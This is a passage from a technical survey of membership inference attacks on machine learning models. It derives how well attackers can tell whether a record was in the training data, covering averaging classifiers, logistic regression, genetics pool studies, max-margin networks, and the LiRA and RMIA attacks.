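In the first row, an attacker who knows exactly how the classifier would behave on the record if it had not been trained on it is right only 52% of the time. In the last row, the same attacker is right 84% of the time, although the classifier gets 92% of new records right. The gap attack does little better than chance in that row because it detects only the records whose margin crosses zero, while membership shifts every margin by 4. The best attack's advantage there is 0.68 and the gap is 0.08, so the rule of thumb that the best attack has at most twice the advantage of the gap attack is far off.

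More data also weakens the global attack faster than the calibrated one. While d/n is small, doubling n halves the global attack's advantage but only divides the calibrated attack's by 1.41. With 100 features, 10,000 records bring the global attack's accuracy down to 50.1%, while bringing the calibrated attack down to the same level would take 4 million. The learner needs about 16 records per feature to keep the calibrated attack's accuracy below 55%.

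These figures are for a perfectly calibrated attacker, which in practice means one with many reference models. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How does Bayesian Sampling help Membership Inference Attacks?*, work out how much noise is added when there are fewer. The attacker subtracts the average score of K reference models from the target's score, which adds some of the reference models' own noise. The variance from differences in training data grows by a factor of 1 + 1/K. The variance from uncertainty about the weights, given fixed training data, grows by a factor of 1 + 1/(KM) if the attacker samples M versions of each reference model. The averaging classifier has only the first kind of variance, so using a single reference model doubles its variance and divides s by 1.41. In the first row of the table, this lowers the calibrated attack from 52.0% to 51.4%. In the last row, the attack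 falls from 84% to 76%, no better than the global threshold, but reaches 83% with ten reference models.

### How good is the Gaussian approximation?

For a fixed record, the bell curves in this example are exact, because the noise is Gaussian. With other kinds of noise they are an approximation that rests on the central limit theorem. The margin is

u·w = (u·u₁ + u·u₂ + … + u·uₙ) / n,

a sum of n independent contributions, each of them small. Such sums are close to Gaussian when n is large.

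The Berry–Esseen theorem bounds the largest difference between the sum's distribution function (the probability of falling below t, as t varies) and the Gaussian one. This error is less than 0.48 times a measure of how heavy-tailed the contributions are, divided by √n. If many features contribute to each product u·uᵢ, the products are roughly bell-shaped and the measure is about 1.6, so the error is at most about 0.76/√n. The advantage of a threshold attack is the difference between two distribution functions, one for members and one for non-members, so the Gaussian approximation to the advantage is off by at most about 1.5/√n.

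The predicted advantage, 0.4√d/√n, shrinks at the same rate as the possible error, so more training data does not make the prediction more accurate relative to its size, but more features do. With 10 features, the predicted advantage is smaller than the possible error, and the theorem cannot show that the attacker has any advantage. With 100 features and 10,000 records, it puts the calibrated attacker's accuracy between 51.2% and 52.8%. With 40,000 features, the error hardly matters. These error bounds are worst cases, and the actual errors are usually smaller.

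The argument covers only how margins vary when the model is retrained. The global threshold attack depends on how margins vary across different records. A sum over training records doesn't make that distribution Gaussian, and its shape depends on the population.

A neural network's margin is not a sum of n independent contributions, because each training step depends on the weights that earlier steps produced. The evidence that margins are approximately Gaussian is empirical. For example, Carlini and colleagues observed roughly bell-shaped log-odds, and Liu and colleagues assume Gaussian margins on similar grounds.

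### Attacks that do not use a threshold

Two distributions can have almost the same distribution function and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose a clinic publishes the exact average weight of the 10,000 patients in a study. It records weights in whole kilograms, except for one person's, which it records as 70.5. There is one feature, so for someone of fairly typical weight s is about 0.01, and an attacker who calls that person a member when the average is high enough is right about 50.2% of the time. But an attacker who multiplies the average by 10,000 is always right, because the result is a whole number if the person was not in the study and ends in .5 if they were. If the clinic rounds the average to the nearest 100 grams, this second attack no longer works.

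Convergence of distribution functions therefore limits threshold rules, while a limit on every rule requires the total variation distance to be small. Aubinais, Gassiat and Piantanida (2023), in *Fundamental Limits of Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, prove a limit of this kind. It covers learners whose weights depend on the training data only through averages, such as the classifier above or least-squares regression with fewer features than records. When members and non-members are equally likely, the advantage of any attack, even one that sees the weights, is at most

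(c + √d / (2√n)) / √n,

where d is the number of averages and c depends on the population and on d. Their proof replaces the distribution of the averages with a Gaussian, once with the target record fixed and once without, and then measures how far apart the two Gaussians are. It needs a version of the central limit theorem that holds in total variation. That version requires the data to be at least partly continuous, which rules out tricks like the one with the half kilogram. The theorem gives the rate at which the advantage falls, but because it leaves c unspecified, it gives no figure for a particular n.

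For data that can take only certain values they get an exact result. Suppose there are K possible records and the k-th has probability p_k. The worst learner, from the point of view of privacy, is one whose weights reveal how many times each possible record occurs in the training set. The best attacker then answers "member" whenever the candidate's kind is more common in the training set than in the population. With a fair coin, the advantage is half the sum, over all kinds, of the average difference between the two frequencies. If the training set is large enough to expect at least one record of every kind, this lies between 0.29 and 0.44 times

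C / √n, where C = Σ √(p_k(1 − p_k)).

If all K kinds are equally likely, C = √(K − 1), and for large n the advantage approaches 0.4√((K − 1)/n). This is the same rule as before, with d replaced by K − 1, the number of frequencies that can vary freely.

To show the effect, Aubinais and colleagues replaced handwritten digits with the nearest of 20 prototypes. After this change, no attack on any learner of the kind they study could have an advantage above 0.07 with 1,000 training pictures, or above 0.02 with 10,000. These limits are still averages over records. In the clinic example, the patient with the half kilogram is certain to be exposed, but belongs to such a rare kind that they add almost nothing to the average.

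The restriction to averages also matters. Least-squares regression with more features than records can fit every training label exactly, including its noise, while its predictions for new records almost never match their labels exactly. Aubinais and colleagues show that the best attack on such a model has an advantage of 1. At the same ratio of features to records, the averaging classifier reveals far less. With slightly more features than records, the calibrated attacker is correct about 69% of the time.

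### The same formula in genetics

Geneticists reached the √(d/n) rule before machine learning researchers. After Homer and colleagues showed that pooled variant frequencies could reveal who was in a group, others asked how many frequencies a study could publish safely. In 2009, Sankararaman, Obozinski and colleagues analysed the likelihood ratio test for this problem in *Genomic privacy and limits of individual detection in a pool*. For d independent variants and a pool of n people, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio approximately follows a bell curve with variance d/n. Its mean is d/(2n) if the person is in the pool and −d/(2n) if not. The means are d/n apart and the standard deviation is √(d/n), so s = √(d/n) again. No other test finds more members than the likelihood ratio test at the same false positive rate.

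Visscher and Hill (2009), in *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies*, derived the same means and variance and turned them into a planning rule. To find a given share of members at a given false positive rate, the attacker needs

d/n = (z₁ + z₂)²,

where z₁ is the point that a standard Gaussian number exceeds with a probability equal to the false positive rate, and z₂ the point below which it falls with a probability equal to the share of members found. Finding 80% of members at a 5% false positive rate takes about 6 independent variants per person in the pool. Finding 99% at a rate of one in a million takes about 50.

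Because nearby variants are correlated, Visscher and Hill estimate that the human genome contains only about 50,000 independent ones. For a pool of 1,000 people, that gives d/n = 50, so s is about 7 and the test is almost never wrong. With a million people, d/n would be 0.05 and the test would be right about 54% of the time.

The attacker also has to know how common each variant is in the population. Estimating this from a reference sample of n* people multiplies s² by n*/(n + n*), which makes it smaller. Visscher and Hill tested their theory by simulating 50,000 independent variants 1,000 times for each setting. The table shows their results for a pool of 10,000 people at a false positive rate of about 5%, next to the formula's predictions.

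| People in the reference sample | Members found, predicted | Members found, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 72% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 47% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 17% | 19% |
| 100 | 8% | 8% |

When the reference sample is as large as the pool, s² is halved, as it is for an attacker on the averaging classifier who trains one reference model. With only 100 people in the reference sample, the attacker finds barely more than the 5% of members that chance would find.

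The test of Homer and colleagues performed much worse with a small reference sample. In the same simulations, with a reference sample of 100 and a pool of 10,000, it misclassified 99.9% of non-members as members. Frequencies estimated from 100 people are so noisy that almost everyone is closer to the pool than to the reference sample.

### Records far from the average

In the averaging classifier nearly all records are about equally exposed. The squared length of a noise vector with 100 features is 100 give or take 14, so s stays close to 0.1 for everybody. Real populations contain more unusual people than that. Azize and Basu (2024), in *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?*, calculate the separation for one chosen record when the attacker sees the exact average of n records. They find that it depends on the record's Mahalanobis distance, which is its distance from the population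 mean with each feature measured in units of that feature's standard deviation. With independent features,

m = (1/n) · Σ (zⱼ − μⱼ)² / σⱼ²,

where zⱼ is the record's value on feature j, and μⱼ and σⱼ are that feature's mean and standard deviation. They call m the leakage score. The best attacker's advantage tends to 2Φ(√m/2) − 1, so √m takes the place of s. Averaged over the population, m is d/n, which recovers the result of Sankararaman and colleagues.

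The proof uses the central limit theorem twice. For each feature, the attacker compares the probability of the published average with and without the record in the data. Each comparison carries very little information, and the attacker adds them up over all d features. Azize and Basu let d grow in proportion to n, so tiny approximation errors in each feature could add up to the size of the signal. A plain Gaussian approximation is too crude for this, so they use an Edgeworth expansion, which adds correction terms for skewness and other departures from the bell curve. They then apply to the sum over features the Lindeberg–Feller theorem, a central limit theorem for independent terms that need not have the same distribution. They need this version because an unusual value on one feature makes that feature's term larger than the others. The features must be independent and have finite moments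 slightly beyond the fourth, but the result doesn't assume a particular distribution.

In simulations with 1,000 records and 5,000 yes-or-no features, the measured ROC curves closely followed the theory for records with leakage scores of 7.75, 5.61 and 3.42. At a 1% false positive rate, the formula gives a detection rate of 68% for the record with a score of 7.75 and 32% for the one with a score of 3.42. The easiest record to detect has the rarer value on every feature, and the hardest has the more common value on every feature.

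For large d, the margin of the averaging classifier gives nearly the same result. If one record in the first row of the table lay ten times as far from the mean as a typical one, its separation would be 1 instead of 0.1, and a calibrated attacker would guess its membership correctly 69% of the time. If such records are rare, the attacker's average accuracy over all records stays at about 52%. How common they are in real data has to be measured, because it can't be derived from the formula.

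Azize and Basu also cover an attacker who has only an imperfect copy of the record, such as an older version of a patient's file. The separation is then multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two versions, after subtracting the population mean from both and rescaling each feature by its spread. At a cosine of 0.5, a separation of 2 falls to 1, and accuracy falls from 84% to 69%. The attack weakens gradually as the copy gets worse, so an attacker doesn't need the exact record.

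### What the attacker has to know about the population

Real features are usually correlated or differ in spread, in which case counting them overstates d. Suppose there are 10,000 training records and 10,000 features, of which 100 have a standard deviation of 10 and the rest have a standard deviation of 1. The high-variance features dominate the margin and its variation between retrainings, so even a calibrated attacker who sees only the margin has a separation of about 0.2 and is right 54% of the time. An attacker who sees the whole average can divide each feature's contribution by its variance before adding them up, which restores a separation of 1 and an accuracy of 69%. But this attacker has to know which features vary most or, if the features are correlated, which combinations of them do.

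Haghifam, Smith and Ullman (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing*, ask how many reference records it takes to learn this. In their setting the data are Gaussian, and the learner publishes the average of n records plus noise whose standard deviation is ρ times that of the data. An attacker who knows the population exactly can succeed once d reaches about

n + n²ρ²,

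where success means catching at least 51% of members while accusing at most 49% of non-members. This is the √(d/n) rule with noise added. The variance of each published feature grows from 1/n to 1/n + ρ², in units of that feature's variance, so s² becomes d/(n + n²ρ²).

The next case is an attacker who knows the population only through reference records. If the attacker knows the covariance (how much each feature varies and how the features vary together) but not the mean, about n or 1/ρ² records are enough, whichever is smaller. If the attacker does not know the covariance either, the attacker needs at least about n + n²ρ² records, however many features there are. With n = 10,000 training records and ρ = 0.1, that is about 100 reference records in the first case and a million in the second, ignoring constant factors.

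The proof uses populations with many hidden directions in which the data vary enormously. An attacker with fewer reference records than hidden directions can't find them all, and the variation along the directions the attacker misses hides the trace of the target record.

Most attacks on neural networks cannot use this much reference data. They compute a fixed score, such as the margin or the loss, and use reference models only to set a threshold for it. Haghifam and colleagues point out that reference data amounting to a constant number of training sets is enough to set this threshold well, and that more data does not help. An attack that uses the reference data to choose the score itself might do much better, so tests based on existing attacks may understate how much a model leaks.

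It is unclear how much this matters for neural networks. The theorem is about published averages and shows that no single attack with few reference records works against every population and learner in the family. Haghifam and colleagues leave open whether any single learner is hard to attack with few reference records but easy to attack with many. An attacker who sees only the margin on the record also cannot reweight the features, however much they know about the population.

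## What does training do to the margin of a record it has seen?

The averaging classifier adds every training record to its weights in the same proportion, whether the record is easy or hard. Most models are instead trained to minimize a loss, so a record's influence depends on how badly the model would otherwise do on it.

Logistic regression is the simplest example. It has the same margin as the averaging classifier, u·w, where u is a record's d features multiplied by its label (+1 or −1) and w is the weights. The learner minimizes

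average of log(1 + e^(−margin)) over the n training records + (λ/2d)·|w|².

The second term is a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, and λ sets its strength. At the minimum the slope of this expression is zero, and so

w = (d/λn) · [(1 − p₁)u₁ + (1 − p₂)u₂ + … + (1 − pₙ)uₙ],

where pᵢ is the probability that the trained model gives to the correct class of record i. A record that the model gets right with 99% confidence counts a fiftieth as much as one at 50%. The weights are still a sum over the training records, but the badly fitted ones dominate it.

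### A member's margin is a non-member's margin after one step

Tan and colleagues worked out what this does to the margin of a single record. Suppose the learner trains once without the record, which then has margin m₀, and once with it, which gives margin m. They prove that, as n and d grow in a fixed ratio, m has the same distribution as the value that minimizes

log(1 + e^(−m)) + (m − m₀)² / (2γ).

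Mathematicians call this operation a proximal step. The first term is the record's own loss, which falls as its margin rises. The second is the cost of moving away from m₀, the margin that the other records and the penalty favour. The number γ determines how cheap it is to move. Setting the slope to zero gives

m = m₀ + γ(1 − p), with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

Training on a record always increases its margin, moving the model's output towards the record's label. The increase is largest for records that the model would have got wrong without it.

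The proof counts the record's own loss as part of the penalty. A known theorem then describes the solution for the remaining n − 1 records through six numbers, including γ, and a single record does not change these numbers in the limit. Adding the record moves the weights along the record's features by an amount proportional to the slope of its loss. The slope of the logistic loss has magnitude 1 − p, which gives the formula.

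Least-squares regression has a simpler version, which *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* takes from classical statistics:

error as a member = (1 − h) × error as a non-member.

Here h is the record's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly its features influence the fit. Leverage averages d/n over the training records. With ten records per feature, training on a record removes about a tenth of the error on that record. With two records per feature, it removes about half. Once there are as many features as records, it removes all of the error.

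### The best attack on logistic regression

Tan and colleagues assume Gaussian features. The margin of a fixed non-member then follows a bell curve over the random draw of the training set, with some mean a and standard deviation σ. The proximal step turns this curve into the member's distribution. If φ is the height of the standard bell curve, the two densities are

non-member: φ((m − a)/σ) / σ

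member: φ((m − γ(1 − p) − a)/σ) · (1 + γp(1 − p)) / σ.

The last factor appears because the step moves low margins further than high ones, which narrows the distribution. The best single-query adversary applies the likelihood ratio test to these curves, so its advantage is the area between them where the second is higher. No closed formula exists for a, σ and γ, so Tan and colleagues solve the six equations numerically. To check the theorem, they took four fixed records and, for each one, trained 500 models with it and 500 without it, using 500 other training records each time. The histograms closely matched the predicted curves.

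The next table applies the formulas to four records with σ = 1. The "after training" columns show where the step moves a margin that starts at the mean in the first column.

| Mean margin as a non-member | After training, γ = 1 | Best advantage, γ = 1 | After training, γ = 10 | Best advantage, γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.23 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 1.63 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2.11 | 0.06 | 2.66 | 0.38 |
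| 4 | 4.02 | 0.01 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

With γ = 1, the attacker can barely detect the membership of a record that the model would get comfortably right even without training on it, and is correct about 50.5% of the time (last row). For a record that the model would usually get wrong without training on it, the attacker's advantage is 0.33. In the averaging classifier, membership shifted all of these margins equally.

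### More parameters than records

Tan and colleagues then let the number of parameters per record, d/n, grow without bound while λ stays fixed. As d/n grows, γ grows at least in proportion, so each training record becomes easier to fit, and the model's outputs on fresh records shrink towards zero. In the limit, every non-member has a margin near 0 and a loss near log 2 (about 0.693), while the margins of members go to infinity and their losses to 0. A global threshold attack then reaches an advantage of 1 without reference models or any knowledge of the population. Tan and colleagues state this for any fixed threshold on the loss, but the threshold has to be below 0.693, because with a higher one the attack would label every record a member.

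A model with outputs near zero may still classify well, because those outputs can have the right sign. One analysis studies this using data in which a few strong features determine the label and many weak features are irrelevant to it. Each record has its own combination of weak features, which the learner can use to fit that record's label, even if the label is noisy, without much effect on other records. The analysis proves that as the number of weak features grows, the membership inference advantage goes to 1 and the test error falls.

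However, the advantage goes to 1 under a fixed penalty, while the proof that the error falls needs a penalty that goes to infinity. Under a very strong penalty, all outputs are near zero and every pᵢ is near one half, so the weights become proportional to the plain average and logistic regression is again the averaging classifier. One of Tan and colleagues' examples has five training records per strong feature and the same total variance in the strong and weak features. The separation for a typical record then levels off at 2/√5, or about 0.9, however many weak features there are, and a calibrated attacker is right about 67% of the time. The proofs therefore don't show one model that becomes both more accurate and fully exposed. The numerical solutions are better evidence of a conflict between accuracy and privacy. With the penalty tuned for the lowest test error, adding weak features lowered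 the error and raised the best attacker's advantage.

If all features vary equally, a strong penalty does not help in this way, because the separation of the averaging classifier is √(d/n), which grows without limit as d/n increases. Other convex learners also have this problem on some kinds of data. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (Levi and Dagan, 2026) builds on a proof that any learner with low error on all distributions exposes a constant share of its training records on at least one of them. That distribution is chosen separately for each learner, so the proof is not evidence about typical data.

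### An attacker who does not know the label

An attacker who knows the label always succeeds against linear regression with more parameters than records. *Parameters or Privacy* therefore considers an attacker who knows a record's features and the model's prediction but not the label. The data are Gaussian, and the model uses d features from a larger set. The learner picks the smallest weights that fit the training data exactly.

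A member's prediction equals its label, so its spread is that of the labels, however large the model. A non-member's prediction shrinks towards zero as d grows. Both follow bell curves centred on zero, and if the model uses only a small part of the available features, a typical record gives

spread for members / spread for non-members = √(d/n − 1).

At d/n = 2 the curves coincide and this attacker learns nothing, but an attacker who knew the label would always be right. At d/n = 5 the ratio is 2. Yeom and colleagues' comparison of two centred bell curves, made for regression errors, then applies and gives an advantage of 0.32 and an accuracy of 66%. At d/n = 101 the ratio is 10 and the accuracy is 90%. Here the attacker answers "member" when the prediction is far from zero. Simulations with 100 training records and 3,000 features agreed closely with the theory.

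In this setting, a ridge penalty makes the attack easier when the model has many more parameters than records. The penalty shrinks the predictions for both groups, but it shrinks those for non-members more, so the groups become easier to tell apart. In the logistic regressions of Tan and colleagues, a stronger penalty made the attack harder. The two papers differ in the loss, the kind of features and whether the attacker knows the label, and neither isolates which difference reverses the effect. It is therefore unsafe to assume that regularization protects members in general.

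*Parameters or Privacy* also simulates less idealized problems. In one, a hospital measures a patient's blood glucose at 128 irregular times and fits a curve made of up to 1,024 cosine waves. Each record is a point in time, and the attacker wants to know whether the patient was at the hospital at a particular moment. Once there were more waves than measurements, adding waves increased the attacker's advantage. Regression on random nonlinear features behaved the same way.

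### What happened in neural networks

No comparable formula covers deep networks, so Tan and colleagues trained them at different widths and attacked them.

| Task | Network | Training records | Reference models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100: sorting shoppers into 100 types | Two layers | 10,000 | 50 |
| CIFAR-10: sorting pictures into 10 classes | ResNet18, a convolutional network | 25,000 | 50 |
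| Multi30K: translating English into German | Transformer | 14,500 sentence pairs | 15 |

The attack compared each record's loss with a threshold. It used reference models to set a separate threshold for each picture and sentence, and one global threshold for the shopper data. Global thresholds gave similar trends on the pictures and sentences. The reference models trained on random samples from the same pool as the target's training data, so the attacker was well informed.

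When Tan and colleagues stopped each network at its best validation accuracy, wider networks had lower test error but leaked more, which is the conflict the theory describes. With longer training, the attacker's advantage kept rising after the test error had flattened. A network that classifies all its training records correctly still has some loss on them, and gradient descent keeps increasing their margins to reduce it. The loss on fresh records falls more slowly, so the two loss distributions keep moving apart while the number of correct predictions stays the same.

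This helps explain why Rahmani and colleagues saw the calibrated attack improve late in training while the accuracy gap stayed the same. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) confirms that most attacks are still more accurate where the gap is wider, across datasets, network designs and training algorithms. But a developer who monitors only the test error will not notice the leak growing.

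Width is less of a problem than the first experiment suggests. Tan and colleagues next trained each network only until the attack reached a chosen advantage, which took fewer epochs for wider networks. At equal advantage, the wider networks had lower test error. When they stopped training at equal test error, the wider networks leaked less. They found the same ordering for CIFAR-10 networks trained with differential privacy, and when they measured the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. They call this a "blessing of dimensionality" and suggest that large networks learn the general structure of the data faster than they memorize individual records. They did not identify the mechanism or prove that the effect is general, and it appeared only at sufficiently low error. All the comparisons rely on loss thresholds, and a stronger attack might rank the widths differently.

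### Networks that settle on the largest margin

If training continues long after a network has fitted its data, a theorem partly predicts the final state. It applies to networks in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Two-layer networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, have this property if the output layer has no constant term. If the average training loss falls below 1/n, so that the network classifies every training record correctly, and training proceeds in infinitely small steps, the weights keep growing, but their direction converges. The limiting direction is that of a stationary point of the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every training record a margin of at least 1.

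At such a point, only the training records with the smallest margin contribute to the weights. *Provable Privacy Attacks on Trained Shallow Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Vardi and Safran, 2024) uses this to prove that one query can reveal membership. The proof assumes that the training records are nearly orthogonal, meaning that the dot product of any two, multiplied by n, is small compared with a record's squared length.

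1. The output on a record x is a weighted combination of the dot products between x and the training records that contribute to the weights.
2. If x is a non-member, all of these dot products are small, and so is the output.
3. If x is a member, the other training records add almost nothing to its output, so x must itself contribute in order to have a positive margin.
4. Only records with the smallest margin contribute, so every member has exactly that margin, M.

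With high probability, therefore, the output has absolute value M for a member and a vanishing fraction of M for a fresh record. The attacker doesn't need the label or the weights. If M is unknown, the attacker can use a list of candidates that contains at least one member, because the largest absolute output on the list is then M. Smorodinsky and colleagues also cover clustered data on which a network can learn to classify new records, so the result can also apply to models that generalize.

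Records are nearly orthogonal only when there are very few of them. For data spread evenly over a sphere, n must be well below the square root of the number of input dimensions. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 dimensions, whose square root is about 55, and Tan and colleagues trained their networks on 25,000 pictures. Pictures also resemble one another far more than random points on a sphere do. The theory's other assumptions are just as unrealistic. Real networks have many layers and are trained with finite steps, and training usually stops long before the direction of the weights settles, because the gradient shrinks exponentially as margins grow.

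The effect partly persists outside the theory's conditions. Smorodinsky and colleagues trained networks with 10,000 hidden neurons on 20 points from two overlapping Gaussian clouds. By the theory, separation should take at least about 400 dimensions. But nearly all test points fell below the smallest training margin at 100 dimensions, and about 80% did at 20 dimensions. Since no training point lies below that margin, using it as the attack threshold would give an advantage of about 0.8 at 20 dimensions. However, a network trained on only 20 examples of such noisy data is badly overfitted, so even the gap attack should do well against it.

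Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern for support vector machines, linear models that maximize the smallest margin directly. They trained theirs to tell aeroplanes from cars using 200 small grey pictures, each reduced to between 10 and 1,900 random combinations of its pixels. With more combinations, validation error fell and the best attacker's advantage on one chosen picture rose.

### When an exact fit gives members away, and when it does not

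Aubinais and colleagues have a more general result about overfitting, which requires no particular model. Suppose that the loss on a training record is at most ε with probability at least 1 − α. An attacker who answers "member" whenever the loss is at most ε then finds at least a share 1 − α of the members, and so

advantage ≥ 1 − α − P(loss on a fresh record ≤ ε).

For any model that predicts a continuous quantity, the last term vanishes as ε goes to zero. Training until the loss is almost zero therefore exposes nearly every member, as it does in least-squares regression with more features than records. Aubinais and colleagues showed this with a neural network fitted to a noisy sine function. After 2,500 training steps, the loss was below one millionth on all training records and on almost none of the fresh ones. The attacker still has to choose ε sensibly, because with this threshold the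 attack would have failed if training had stopped before about 2,000 steps.

A confident classifier, by contrast, can have a tiny loss on fresh records too. If 99% of members and 98% of non-members have a loss below ε, the formula guarantees an advantage of only 0.01. Aubinais and colleagues extend their result to classifiers in one narrow case, using the same maximum-margin theory as Smorodinsky and colleagues. The inputs lie evenly on a sphere, the network has two layers, and training starts from weights that already classify every record correctly. All members then end up with exactly the same margin, which a fresh record has with probability zero.

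The guarantee is very weak at realistic sizes. With s input dimensions and n training records, the advantage is at least 1 − s^(3 − ln(s)/4), provided n is at most about √s / (3 ln s). This bound is positive only above roughly 163,000 dimensions, and at that size the theorem covers at most 11 training records. The attack also needs the output to full precision, whereas Smorodinsky and colleagues prove a difference in size that rounding would not hide.

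Overfitting reveals much less about membership when the same record can occur many times. If a training set of 10,000 pictures contains only 20 different ones, a fresh picture is almost certainly identical to several members, and the network gives it the same output as those members, however closely it has fitted the data. This is why the limits that Aubinais and colleagues derived for discrete data hold even for a learner that memorizes everything. Their experiment with handwritten digits also measured the loss in accuracy. The last row of the table is for the 20 prototypes described earlier. The other two sets are larger, which raises the quantity C in their limit.

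| Data | Accuracy, 1,000 pictures | Largest possible advantage | Accuracy, 10,000 pictures | Largest possible advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 98.9% | no limit | 99.4% | no limit |
| Prototypes, C = 9.20 | 98.6% | 0.15 | 98.4% | 0.05 |
| Prototypes, C = 6.74 | 96.8% | 0.11 | 97.7% | 0.03 |
| Prototypes, C = 4.30 | 96.3% | 0.07 | 97.1% | 0.02 |

With 10,000 pictures and the most prototypes, the classifier lost one percentage point of accuracy, and no attack could be right more than 52.5% of the time on average. Digits suit this treatment because a few dozen shapes capture most of what matters. Discrete data alone is not enough. Each shopping record is a discrete set of 600 yes-or-no answers, but if hardly any two shoppers have the same answers, C is far larger than √n and the limit is above 1.

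## How do the strongest one-query attacks work, and how well do they do?

The calibrated attacker on the averaging classifier was given the two bell curves that describe a record's margin when the record is in the training set and when it is not. Nobody can calculate these curves for a deep network, but an attacker can estimate them by training similar networks and observing their outputs on the record. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) of Carlini and colleagues does this, and researchers still compare newer attacks against it.

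### The likelihood ratio attack

For a candidate record, the attacker works through these steps.

1. Draw a random training set from the population and train two reference models on it, one with the record added and one without it. Repeat this N times.
2. Query every reference model on the record, note the probability p of the correct class, and convert it to the log-odds φ = log(p / (1 − p)).
3. Compute the mean and variance of φ for the models trained with the record, and again for the models trained without it. Each pair of numbers defines a bell curve.
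4. Query the target model once and compute its φ. Divide the height of the "with" curve at that value by the height of the "without" curve.
5. Answer "member" if this ratio exceeds a threshold.

Training new models for every candidate would take a lot of computation, so in the experiments the attacker trains 256 models, each on a random half of a fixed pool of data. Every record in the pool is in the training sets of 128 models and missing from the other 128, so the same models can be used to test every candidate. Beyond 64 models the attack improves slowly. With fewer than 64, each curve is fitted to fewer than 32 numbers. That is too few to estimate a separate variance for each record, so using one variance for all records works better.

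As an example with invented numbers, suppose we train three models without a certain hard picture and three with it. The models trained without it give its correct class probabilities of 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73, which are log-odds of −1, 0 and 1. The models trained with it give 0.953, 0.982 and 0.993, or log-odds of 3, 4 and 5. The two curves have means of 0 and 4, and each has a standard deviation of 1. The target model gives 0.95, or log-odds of 2.94. At that point the "with" curve is about 44 times as high as the "without" curve, so the picture is probably in the target's training data.

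An easy picture might have log-odds that average 6 without training on it and 6.5 with it, again with a standard deviation of 1. The target gives its correct class a probability of 0.9975, or log-odds of 5.99. The ratio is 0.88, which slightly favours "non-member". A global threshold attack would instead rank the easy picture as the more likely member, because its loss is lower (0.0025, against 0.051 for the hard one).

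### Why the attack needs the log-odds

A bell curve extends without limit in both directions, but a probability can't exceed 1. The three probabilities 0.953, 0.982 and 0.993 have a mean of 0.976 and a standard deviation of 0.021, so a bell curve fitted to them would put about 13% of its area above 1. The loss has a similar problem because it can't fall below zero. Log-odds can take any value, and across retrained networks they roughly follow a bell curve.

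When the model is very confident, p can round to 1, which makes 1 − p equal 0 and the log-odds impossible to compute. Carlini and colleagues avoid this by calculating 1 − p as the sum of the wrong classes' probabilities, which requires the model's full list of probabilities.

"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" measures what each part of its attack contributes against a CIFAR-10 classifier, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A global threshold on the loss found none of the members. Giving each picture its own threshold, halfway between its average losses with and without training on it, found 1.7%. Replacing the loss with log-odds raised this to 1.9%, and then replacing the halfway threshold with the two fitted curves raised it to 5.6%. That result uses one query per picture. The better-known 8.4% comes from querying the target on 18 shifted and mirrored copies of each picture,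 and most later papers on image classifiers also use 18 queries.

The fitted curves help so much because rare false positives lie in the tail of the "without" distribution. An attacker who only counts how many of 128 models scored higher than the target cannot tell a one-in-a-thousand event from a one-in-a-million event. A fitted curve extrapolates to these rarer events, but the extrapolation is correct only if the tail is Gaussian.

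Offline LiRA, a version of the attack, takes less compute because it trains no models on the candidate. It uses only the "without" curve to calculate how unlikely the target's log-odds would be if the record were a non-member. For the hard picture above, the target would give a score this high about 0.16% of the time if the picture were a non-member. Carlini and colleagues found offline LiRA nearly as strong as the full attack, identifying 7.1% of members compared with 8.4%. Others who ran their code found it much weaker, and the reason is unclear.

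Knowing the population the training data came from matters more to the attacker than knowing the exact network design. On CINIC-10, a larger dataset of images similar to those in CIFAR-10, LiRA did equally well whether or not the reference models' data overlapped with the target's training data. Its true positive rate fell when the attacker's data came from a different source. Against a publicly available CIFAR-10 network, using reference models of a somewhat different size lowered the true positive rate only from 5% to 4%.

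LiRA applies the same threshold on the ratio to every record, but the false positive rate differs between records. With the threshold at 44 and equal spreads, the hard picture above has a false positive rate of 0.16%, while a record whose two curves lie only one standard deviation apart has a rate of about 0.001%. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the pooled figure usually published averages over these different rates, which can distort comparisons between training methods. Offline LiRA avoids the problem if its Gaussian assumption holds, because its threshold is itself a false positive rate for each record.

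### An attack with one or two reference models

*Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2023) introduces RMIA, an attack designed to work when the attacker has only a few reference models. RMIA tests whether the target model fits the candidate record x unusually well compared with other records from the population.

By Bayes' rule, the probability that training on a record would produce this particular model is proportional to

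fit(x) = (target's probability for x) / (average probability for x across models).

The denominator corrects for easy records, which every model gets right. The attacker computes the same quantity for many population records z, and the score is the share of them for which

fit(x) / fit(z) ≥ γ,

where γ is a constant of at least 1. If the share is high enough, the attacker answers "member".

The average in the denominator should cover models trained with the record as well as models trained without it. An attacker who has only models trained without the record can estimate the probability that the others would give it by assuming that training on a record multiplies 1 − p by a constant a. For CIFAR-10 the team used a = 0.3. Suppose one reference model, trained without the candidate, gives it a probability of 0.50. Training on the candidate would raise this to about 0.85, so the average is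 0.675. If the target gives 0.95, the fit is 0.95/0.675, or 1.41. With γ = 1, the score is the share of population records with a fit of at most 1.41. If that share is 97%, an attacker who accuses every record scoring at least this high should have a false positive rate of about 3%.

LiRA uses many models to estimate how much a model's response to a single record varies between retrainings. RMIA needs few reference models because it estimates how much the fit varies across many records within one target model, but it ignores some of the differences between records in how strongly retraining affects them.

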